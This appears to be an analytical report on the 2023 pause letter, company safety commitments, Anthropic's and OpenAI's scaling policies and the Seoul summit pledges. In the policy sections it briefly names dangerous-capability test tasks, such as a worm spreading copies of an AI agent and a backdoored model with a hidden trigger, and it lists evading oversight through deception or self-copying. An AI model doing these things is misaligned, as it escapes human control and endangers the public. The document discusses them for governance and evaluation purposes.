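Altman mentioned the schedule to show that the letter was mistaken, not as a concession. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons for a gap between large training runs. Altman told the senators that the company was so short of GPUs, the specialised chips that run and train models, that "the less people use our products the better", as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records. A company that cannot comfortably serve its customers is in a poor position to start a much larger training run. OpenAI therefore reached "answered" on the scale of acceptance, but it can't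 be credited with "acted on", which requires a reason tied to the request.

If OpenAI had no large training run to stop, it could have announced a six-month pause with little disruption to its work and put pressure on Google to match it. Altman never explained in detail why OpenAI didn't. One plausible reason is that the letter had no rule for restarting, so a company that had publicly accepted the principle of a pause would have found it harder to resume training whenever it liked.

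### Who signed from industry

By 31 March the Future of Life Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives among the signatories. Hardly any of them ran a company that could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4. The best-known from industry included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Evan Sharp of Pinterest and Chris Larsen of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Two signatories did run AI developers. Emad Mostaque headed Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy headed Conjecture, a small laboratory. Neither had built anything like GPT-4, and there is no sign that either had to cancel a training run. Nearly all of these people risked little beyond some criticism by signing, and a pause would have restricted their larger competitors.

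Elon Musk's signature attracted the most suspicion. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and been its biggest early donor, then left its board in 2018 and later attacked its for-profit arm and its dependence on Microsoft's money. On 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the letter's date, he incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada. In April, Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) reported that he had bought thousands of GPUs for an AI project, possibly at Twitter, which he owned. He announced xAI in July, with more than two months left in the six-month pause the letter had requested.

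Reid Hoffman of Inflection AI claimed that Musk and others wanted a pause so that they could catch up and offer their own AI products. Hoffman was also a competitor, and the date Musk incorporated xAI cannot prove his motive. Founding xAI did not break the letter's terms, which allowed anyone to start a company and train models up to the level of GPT-4. But those terms also make Musk's signature weak evidence that a developer would accept a pause, because a new company could work as fast as possible for a year or more without exceeding that level.

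### Why the others signed

In *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec tried to find out what the less famous signatories had wanted. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, speaking to 21 people while others filled in online forms. They wrote the study for a university course and it was not peer reviewed, though the interviewees approved how it represented them.

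Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. They worried more often about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, and a few companies gaining too much power. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, also a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the famous names gave the letter a chance of public impact. Some did share the letter's fears, including James Koppel, a software researcher who thought nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

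The signatories hoped for attention from the public and regulators, and some hoped to make it easier for developers to be careful. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for caution. He believed they had slowed down a little, but admitted that it was impossible to know.

The sample is small, and the quarter or so who replied may not resemble the rest, let alone the tens of thousands who signed later. Most of the interviews also took place in late April and early May, after Pichai and Altman had already answered, when it was easy to say that one had never expected a pause. Even allowing generously for hindsight, many of the letter's supporters considered the demand unrealistic, and the developers may have suspected this when they turned it down.

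### Could one company have stopped?

Tegmark attributed the refusal to competition. In a podcast interview in April he blamed "Moloch", a monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* that some writers on AI use as shorthand for pressures that drive everyone towards a result nobody chose. In September he said corporate leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause, but that no company could stop alone.

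There is some evidence that AI companies were racing one another. When Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today". Google announced a "Code Red" and created a faster review process for AI releases. Several of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed also saw the companies as racing. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause unlikely partly because companies did not trust one another to keep to it.

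Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who signed, was less charitable. He thought the people running these companies saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task) and would not let a group of researchers get in the way. The public record doesn't show which of them was right, because nobody can check private conversations. But an executive who wanted to stop and feared only his rivals could easily have shown it by saying publicly that his company would stop if certain named competitors did. Neither Pichai nor Altman said this in 2023.

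### The objections and the organisers' replies

Developers and their allies also had practical objections, and these deserve an answer whatever their motives were.

Kahn pointed out that the letter called for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. Without verification, a pause would have been unfair to honest companies. If two firms announced a pause in April and one secretly continued its training run under another project name, by October that firm would have a better model, and the other would have lost customers and perhaps staff. The organisers proposed tracking computing power, but the means to do so did not yet exist. The letter also proposed watermarks for AI-generated material, which Kahn took to be partly a means of catching violators. Watermarks could at best reveal that a company had released a forbidden model, not that it was training one.

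Pichai and Andrew Ng both concluded that a pause would need government enforcement, but Senator Booker ruled out a pause in May because no body existed to enforce it.

**Rivals would gain.** Altman raised China at the hearing, when Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency. He said one danger was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He was talking about regulation in general, but the argument applies even more directly to a pause. The Future of Life Institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing systems that might be uncontrollable. Aguirre also told Axios that rushing to "fundamental disruption" was not necessarily a race worth winning. The second argument only persuades people who already think the next generation of models might be uncontrollable. A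 developer who expects the next model to be somewhat better and somewhat riskier than GPT-4 will still see an advantage in building it first.

Altman was right that the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". But the institute had proposed training computation as the measure two weeks before he spoke at MIT, and in May he said that computation would be the easiest threshold to write into law. The institute did not know how much computation had been used to train GPT-4, but OpenAI did. His objection still has some force because computation is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. If he was also right that future gains would come from something other than size, a cap on computation would have missed more and more of them.

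Ng objected that the pause would delay AI's benefits. He called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and cited new uses of AI in education, healthcare and food. The organisers replied that the pause would not affect products already on the market. That addresses most of Ng's examples, which were uses he could already see, but not any benefits a stronger model would have made possible six months sooner, which the organisers argued were worth giving up.

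It was unclear what would happen after a six-month pause. At the Senate hearing, Altman wondered whether companies would then pause for another six months or start thinking about rules. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model had to pass, rather than a pause of fixed length. The institute's "central hope" was that competing companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely, and that it would help build the political will for regulation. But the institute had not said who would bring the companies together or what would happen if they failed to agree.

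Altman also argued for continuing development. OpenAI's approach was to release systems while they were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect", so that people and institutions could find their faults and work out what rules they needed. He thought that building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would go badly. This is an argument against secrecy and sudden jumps in capability more than against the letter, which would have let OpenAI keep releasing and improving models at the level of GPT-4. His argument would count against a pause if companies came out of one with much larger models than they would otherwise have built next.

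By September, Tegmark was framing the issue more as Altman did. According to The Decoder, he wanted companies to pause work on more powerful models until those models could meet agreed safety standards, and thought that agreeing on the standards would "naturally cause the pause". He had replaced the six-month period with a condition. Both men could say they wanted standards, but Tegmark wanted companies to stop training stronger models until the standards existed. In the Future of Life Institute's statement on the letter's expiry that month, Aguirre complained that the companies admitted "the potential need for a pause" but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it might happen.

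## From the pause letter to company safety policies, 2023

Aguirre's complaint of 21 September 2023 was already out of date, because on 19 September Anthropic had published a policy with a written promise to stop training under stated conditions. OpenAI published a similar document in December. Both companies had found a kind of stop they could accept without interrupting their work at the time, but neither had come to agree with the pause letter.

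### What the companies promised the White House

The White House called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May 2023, and two months later seven companies made voluntary commitments on safety. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

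The text of July, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments. The companies agreed to:

1. test models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its faults;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased weights against theft;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
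5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. research harms to society, such as bias;
8. build frontier systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of these commitments is a promise to stop training or withhold a release, though the one on red-teaming comes closest. If a company's testers got usable instructions for a nerve agent out of a new model a week before launch, the company would have kept its first commitment by running the tests. It would keep the sixth by publishing a report, which could omit details too dangerous to disclose. It has not promised to delay the launch. The White House wrote in its introduction that companies have a duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public, but that statement is not one of the numbered commitments and includes no test for whether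 a product is safe.

The commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, and the White House named GPT-4 as an example of a released model. The July text therefore covered almost the same models that campaigners had asked companies not to train in the March pause letter. The companies instead agreed on how to test and describe these models, and in the eighth commitment they promised to go on building them. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted that the commitments gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

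The White House list influenced what came next by naming dangers for companies to test for, including weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. Two months later, Anthropic used the same dangers as triggers for stricter safeguards in its safety policy.

### Anthropic's policy, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes. Anthropic wrote it with advice from ARC Evals, a nonprofit team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. Paul Christiano, whose research centre housed the team, was developing a general template for such policies, and Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, also helped with the idea. People in the field call these documents responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. "Scaling"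 here means making models more capable, through either more computation or better methods.

Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely copying the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs.

| Level | What a model at this level can do | Security needed to hold the model | Safeguards needed to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | None | None |
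| ASL-2 (Claude 2, in 2023) | Shows early signs, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Protection against opportunistic thieves | Ordinary practice, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of acting and copying itself alone | Hackers and terrorists are unlikely to steal the weights, and states could do so only at significant expense | Experts try for many dozens of hours per topic and fail to get seriously dangerous help |
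| ASL-4 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

The policy has two columns of safeguards because Anthropic distinguished the danger of using a model from the danger of having one that could be stolen. The security measures had to be in place before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, so the policy could stop a training run as well as restrict products. The safeguards on use could wait until someone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model.

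Anthropic set a model's safety level by its underlying knowledge and abilities. It ignored refusal training, because a thief could remove that training for less than 1 percent of what the model cost to build.

Testing had to happen every three months and after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. The tests were supposed to trigger when a model would still need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. If a model fell just short of the trigger at one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next, and it would still need about one and a half times more to become dangerous while the evaluators tested it. This design is sensible if the evaluators set the trigger at the right point.

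Anthropic set a numerical threshold for the alarm on a model's ability to act alone. It listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to write a worm that would install copies of an AI agent on badly protected computers. Another was to retrain a small open model so that it insulted anyone who asked for its birthday and otherwise behaved normally. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and the alarm went off if it passed half the tasks, which means three of the five. Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change. It set no numerical threshold for weapons and hacking, and was still working out with outside experts which attacks to worry about.

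If an alarm went off and the security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and continue. If not, it would pause training and investigate, and there were three possible outcomes:

- The test had been too cautious. Anthropic would write a new test, update the policy and resume.
- The model really was close to the next level. Training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security in place.
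- The model had already passed the threshold. Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its leaders would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to pause scaling or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety procedures. It committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keeping existing customers supplied with older models during one. These commitments go beyond a general statement of principle, because planning for lost revenue makes it harder for a company to use that loss as an excuse not to pause.

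Anthropic's promise did not depend on what its rivals did. In a footnote, the company wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. But it allowed an exception for emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help in the defence, Anthropic could imagine a "substantial loosening" of the restrictions. It would do this only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

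### The British request and OpenAI's framework

In the weeks before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and issued guidance on what to include. One heading in the guidance was "responsible capability scaling". *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this as setting progressively higher levels of risk and tying stricter measures to each. Anthropic's policy has the same basic design. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it would like every frontier developer to adopt one.

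The British government had not backed the six-month pause, but a few months later it asked companies for documents that could include a conditional pause. This request counts as an endorsement on the scale of acceptance. The government had no power to make companies include a promise to stop, however, and a company could respond by describing what it already did.

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December. The framework rates each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI may release a model only if it is rated medium or below once safeguards are in place, and may continue developing it only if it is rated high or below. A model rated high also needs better protection for its weights.

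OpenAI's risk ratings took safeguards into account, while Anthropic's safety levels did not. If a model could coach a novice through making a weapon but stopped doing so in tests once refusals and filters were added, OpenAI could rate it medium and release it. Anthropic would class the same model as ASL-3 because of its underlying capability, then ask whether its security and filters met the ASL-3 standard. The practical results might often be similar, but OpenAI's approach depends more on the safeguard tests being accurate, and in 2023 users regularly got around the refusals of every major chatbot.

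### The case for a conditional pause

Evan Hubinger made the most direct attempt to win over supporters of the pause letter in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), posted that October. At the top of the post, he disclosed that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had worked on drafting its responsible scaling policy (RSP). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, and should write that condition into an RSP and campaign for that RSP. He argued that someone with no such condition wants a permanent stop, which he thought unrealistic for the time being.

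He also had a political argument. The strictest parts of an RSP apply only to models that don't exist yet, and he thought companies and governments were far more willing to give up possible future value than value they already had. Early commitments would then lead to regulation. Once perhaps 80 percent of companies had made them, he argued, governments would know how to handle the reckless remainder, because they are good at dealing with such holdouts.

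Hubinger's plan depended on the difference between capability tests, which measure whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and safety tests, which measure whether it would try. He believed evaluators could already test capabilities reliably with enough care, but nobody knew how to test safety. He wanted RSPs to acknowledge openly that the safety tests were missing. If scientists had not developed them by the time models became capable of taking over, companies would not be able to proceed until they had. A company that took this rule seriously might have to stop for many years, so his proposal was stricter than its critics thought.

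Hubinger had written that nobody was willing to defend the six-month pause, but a commenter under *RSPs are pauses done right* defended it. He did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the chance of extinction from each tenfold increase in computation below 1 percent, and a 1 percent chance amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. He wanted a moratorium on scaling until internationally acceptable RSPs were in place. Hubinger asked when such a pause would ever end. Both expected the result to be something like an RSP, but they disagreed about whether companies should keep training while it was being written. Altman and Max Tegmark disagreed on the same point that September.

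Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said in a podcast interview on 6 October that he had some sympathy for people who wanted to stop, but that stopping, whether indefinitely or for a set period, didn't make much sense to him.

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky described his ideal pause, which was more drastic than RSPs. It would cover improvements to general AI capabilities, some of the most useful hardware, and the research that enables such improvements. It would end only when the next step clearly carried negligible catastrophic risk, and would resume before the step after that. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades or more in this cycle. He backed RSPs as something companies would accept in the meantime.

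In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky restated the case for if-then commitments as a compromise between people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Such commitments also give companies a deadline to plan around. Anthropic reported that its security and testing teams had to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

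I would not discount the argument for that reason, since people with no such ties made it too.

Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on the major companies to make detailed if-then commitments promptly and under independent scrutiny. The paper proposed these only as an interim measure until regulation was complete, and recommended that governments prepare to license the most capable systems and to halt their development. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano similarly argued that good policies make a pause more likely but cannot substitute for regulation, because not every company will adopt them.

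### The case against

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos, who had spent about ten months working on AI standards, compared Anthropic's policy with ordinary risk management. Other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable and express it as a probability. American regulators, for example, require a nuclear reactor design to keep core damage below one event in 10,000 years. Anthropic started with model capabilities and never said how likely a catastrophe would be if a model stayed just under the threshold. The company called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, and that nobody could hold the company to such a vague word.

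This seems to me the best of the objections, though his own numbers are much weaker.

He reported that forecasters and safety researchers he had asked put the yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system at several percent, and as high as 5 percent. This was an informal survey of people he knew, but it shows how much informed people disagreed about a risk that the policy did not quantify.

Campos also attacked the escape clause for companies with reckless rivals, which he called the "white knight clause". He argued that it "kills commitments" because every company thinks itself responsible. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version, and criticized ARC Evals more, for offering the clause as an option in its template. A commenter argued that he had missed the real disagreement, which was whether weak rules now make strong rules later easier or harder to pass. Campos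 doubted there would be time to tighten rules gradually, as aviation had done over decades, crash after crash.

Andrea Miotti, who worked at Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI, thought the conditions would come too late. Miotti (2023) argued in *Taking control* that development under an RSP continues until a test shows that a model is dangerous, whereas companies in other high-risk industries must first show that their plans are safe. Waiting for the evidence makes little sense if the evidence is a model that could already do the damage. He wanted a worldwide cap on training computation at 10^24 operations, roughly his figure for ChatGPT, and advance proof of safety for large systems below the cap. He quoted Tegmark's remark that "responsible scaling" sounded like the work of the lobbyists who coined "clean coal".

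Some of Miotti's criticisms don't match Anthropic's policy. He wrote that RSPs need not specify whether a company will pause, but Anthropic's did, and it also specified what would happen to the weights. The policy's early alarm was also meant to catch a model before it became dangerous. His point about safeguards is better supported. Anthropic admitted that it did not yet know what would make an ASL-4 model safe, and one participant in the online dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called the policy an "IOU" on the most important questions.

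### Pausing together

Campos suggested that companies could also make a reciprocal promise to commit to adequate measures if all other large laboratories did so, with reliable enforcement and government approval under competition law. Unlike Pichai's vague remarks, this would have made clear to rivals what they had to do.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would be told and would pause related work, even if their own models had passed. Researchers would then study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place, and work would resume only when the models met agreed safety thresholds. Because its competitors would also pause, a developer would lose much less by reporting a failure honestly.

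Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the first, developers would pause voluntarily, under public pressure alone. In the second, they would agree among themselves to pause. In the third, one auditor would test every participant's models, and in the fourth, the law would require both the tests and the pause. The voluntary version would be no firmer than an RSP. The agreement raises a competition law problem, which Alaga and Schuett treated as a major obstacle, because antitrust authorities exist to stop rivals from jointly holding back products. Without a law, a developer could also decline to join and use the pause to catch up.

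No group of developers adopted the scheme in 2023, which left each company with whatever it had promised on its own.

### Thresholds, judges and the cost of stopping

A conditional commitment can achieve what a pause would only if someone can measure whether a model has reached the threshold, someone outside the company judges the result, and the company keeps its word when stopping is expensive.

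Anthropic had a measurable threshold for a model's ability to act alone, based on sample tasks it expected to replace, but had published none for biological weapons, the risk it was studying first. IAPS made verifiable thresholds its leading recommendation to Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but even a good test cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because someone may later draw the ability out with a better method. Hubinger was more confident in capability tests, and his plan depended on them for years.

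Anthropic's policy had no neutral judge. A designated officer reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company had created to help oversee it. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. If a test indicated danger, Anthropic itself would decide whether the test had been too cautious, and a company in a hurry would have a reason to decide that it had. ARC Evals had helped test an earlier model, but it had also advised on the policy and could not order anyone to stop. Anthropic mentioned external audits only in its guesses about ASL-4. The Carnegie Endowment found that company policies included plans for outside audits, but a company that plans to hire an auditor can still choose which one and ignore the findings.

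Nobody knew whether Anthropic would keep its promise under pressure, because the promise had not been tested. The company's evaluations had put a model similar to Claude 2 below ASL-3, so keeping the promise in 2023 required tests and security work but no halt. Hubinger was probably right that companies give up future value more easily than present value. But once an evaluation triggers a pause, the loss is immediate, and by then the company will have spent heavily on the model and its competitors may be close behind.

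People who had worked on the idea disagreed about what the promise had been. According to a later comment under Hubinger's post, Karnofsky said in an interview that RSPs were never meant as a promise to pause regardless of what others did. Anthropic's first policy is hard to read as such a promise, given its footnote about other companies' models. The second version, in October 2024, allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a dangerous threshold, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on competitors.

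## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and what the signatories published

Until May 2024, every company that had promised to stop under stated conditions had written its own promise. On 21 May, the opening day of the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies accepted a common text. It contains no thresholds, but each company agreed to set its own and publish them in a safety framework by the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. Most of the text therefore commits the companies to making more detailed commitments later. The exception is a sentence in the fourth paragraph that makes a direct commitment about models a company cannot make safe enough.

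### What the companies agreed to do

The companies first affirmed a list of current good practices that repeats the White House commitments of July 2023 almost item for item. All seven companies that made those commitments in July also signed at Seoul. The new material is in eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA reproduces. Each company agreed to:

- I: assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking account of tests by outsiders;
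- II: set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close its models are to them;
- III: explain how it will find and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased weights;
- IV: set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model;
- V: keep investing in its ability to do all this;
- VI: assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work;
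- VII: report publicly on its progress, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society;
- VIII: explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess its models and its framework.

Under Paragraph II, each company chooses its own threshold. The company should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it arrived at the threshold, and give specific examples of situations it would consider intolerable. It can define the threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people will use the model. Anthropic's safety levels and OpenAI's ratings after safeguards would both qualify. The threshold need not be a number, although it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed it. The paragraph does not define how many deaths or how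 much damage makes a risk severe.

Two signatories can therefore treat the same model differently. Suppose Firm E sets its threshold at helping a novice make a known pathogen, and Firm F sets its threshold at helping an expert invent a new one. Both then build a model that can coach novices but can't help experts. Firm E has to hold its model back unless it finds a safeguard that works. Firm F can release its model immediately, and both firms have kept the Seoul commitments.

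Under Paragraph IV, a company must have a procedure for continuing to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the risk remaining after mitigations is below the threshold. In the extreme, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold. These terms cover training as well as release, and the White House commitments had nothing like them.

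Paragraph IV sets no time limit on a stop. The pause letter had asked for at least six months, but a company that stops under paragraph IV has to wait until it finds a mitigation that works, which might take a week or might never happen. The paragraph also makes no exception for the actions of rivals, whereas even Anthropic's 2023 policy had one for an emergency caused by a reckless rival.

The wording still leaves room for evasion. A company that expects to have a good safeguard in three months could argue that mitigations *can* be applied and keep training until then. The procedure in the first part of paragraph IV should prevent this, but it relies on the company's own assessment of the remaining risk. The definition of frontier AI also limits the commitments to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company a year behind the leaders, as several signatories were, could therefore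 build a model that crosses its own threshold and, on a literal reading, have no obligation under paragraph IV.

The biggest gap is the revision clause. Because the science is changing, it lets companies change their "approaches" to the commitments' three general outcomes, which the text defines as paragraphs I to VIII, if they publicly explain the changes and give reasons. Paragraph IV, which contains the promise to stop, serves only the outcome that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". A company could therefore drop that promise, publish its reasons, and claim to be keeping the Seoul commitments. A stricter reader could reply that the clause is about methods, and that refusing to deploy a dangerous model is not a method. The wording allows the looser reading, though I doubt that the drafters intended it.

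The company also judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. Governments and outside evaluators may contribute, but a company could state under paragraph VIII that they play no part. The text creates no body to check the frameworks, hear complaints, impose penalties or remove a company from the list. A company that broke its commitments would risk bad publicity, but the public would learn of the breach mainly from what the company chose to publish under paragraph VII.

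### Who signed

Nine of the 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French, and Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean. Two were from the United Arab Emirates: the technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation. The Chinese signatory was Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai.

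The hosts emphasized the Chinese and Emirati signatures, with some justification. The usual argument against a pause in 2023 was that China would not take part, and a Chinese developer, Zhipu, had now accepted the same stop clause as OpenAI. But under the commitments each company is to consult its home government on thresholds, and the Chinese government had not committed itself to any. China sent officials to Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement the next day.

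Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, as MLex reported, which brought the total to 20 signatories. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, Magic is a small American developer of coding models, and MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese. They signed three days before the Paris summit opened, so any without a framework ready were almost certain to miss the deadline.

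The most important absentees are Alibaba and DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had startled American competitors a few weeks before the Paris summit. Chinese developers also have their own AI Safety Commitments. METR, formerly ARC Evals, links to a Carnegie Endowment article on how these mirror the Seoul text, with DeepSeek named in the headline. The Chinese commitments may be a partial substitute, but DeepSeek has still not published a framework.

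### What the signatories said about stopping

The UK government's press release quotes representatives of 13 of the 16 companies, all except Mistral, Naver and Samsung. None of the 13 mentions halting, delaying or withholding a model, although the bullet points at the top of the release include the commitment not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds.

Google DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue, spoke of setting "best practices". David Zapolsky of Amazon stressed transparency about how companies manage risk, and G42's Kiril Evtimov promised rigorous frameworks and transparent governance. Brad Smith of Microsoft said that companies had to keep adapting their policies to the science. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who had declined to support a pause when she testified to the Senate a year earlier, called for effective regulation alongside corporate accountability.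 Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, hoped the commitments would lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

Anthropic's omission of a pause is the most surprising. In 2023 it had told the British government that its commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part of its policy, but at Seoul its head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, spoke instead of rigorous policies, red-teaming and work with outside experts. Reid Hoffman, who had accused the organisers of the pause letter of virtue signalling, called the Seoul commitments, a version of the same idea, "a crucial step forward" in managing the most severe risks.

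Two of the statements are in tension with paragraph IV. Nick Clegg of Meta used his to promote Llama 3, whose weights Meta had published, and the value of "democratizing access" to AI. Najwa Aaraj said the Technology Innovation Institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models. A company that serves a model over the internet can withdraw it if a later test goes badly, but a company that has published the weights cannot. A decision by either of these signatories not to deploy a model would therefore work only if made before release.

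In the release, only people from outside the companies talked about stopping. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, welcomed the companies' commitment "to halt their models where they present extreme risks" until they could make them safe, and said regulation would have to accompany it. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, welcomed the agreement to set "red lines". Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese research centre on long-term AI, wanted different companies' thresholds to be interoperable, which the commitments don't require.

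Press quotes are poor evidence of what a company will do, and companies can't be expected to highlight the most burdensome clause in an agreement. Still, the companies could choose which parts of the text to mention, and they left out the only part that resembled a pause.

### The governments' promise and the Paris summit

Governments also made promises at the summit. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders from ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration on international cooperation on AI on 21 May. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed a more specific ministerial statement on 22 May. The signatories included the United States, Britain, France, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

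The ministers undertook to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including agreeing when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without appropriate mitigations. They aimed to work out proposals with companies, academics and civil society for discussion ahead of the French summit. They named two capabilities to start with. One was meaningfully helping "non-state actors" to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself without help.

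According to the UK government, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they "won't release their models", and countries would work together to determine when risks become severe. If this had worked, the public could have compared Firm E's and Firm F's thresholds with the governments'. Paragraph II was written with this in mind, since it calls for company thresholds to align with relevant international agreements.

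The governments never agreed on the shared thresholds that were their half of the plan. The AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, ended without any. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its main statement, which was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. The statement noted the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits but did not add to them. Neither the United States nor Britain signed. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. JD Vance, the US vice president, who in 2023 had thought it "way too early" for Congress to act, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

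The ministers did keep a smaller promise, to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Bengio led the report, and its first full edition came out in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. It could inform shared thresholds but not replace them. On the six steps of acceptance, the governments got no further than "signed" on those thresholds, so each company had to decide for itself what counted as a severe risk.

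### How many published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) first compared them in August 2024. Google DeepMind had published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four published frameworks that September. The fourth was probably from Magic, which had not yet signed the commitments. Thirteen of the 16 signatories had still not published one.

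Most of the others published close to the deadline. Soon after the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 documents, one from Magic and ten from the original 16 signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. xAI's was a draft, so nine or ten of the original 16 had delivered, depending on whether a draft counts.

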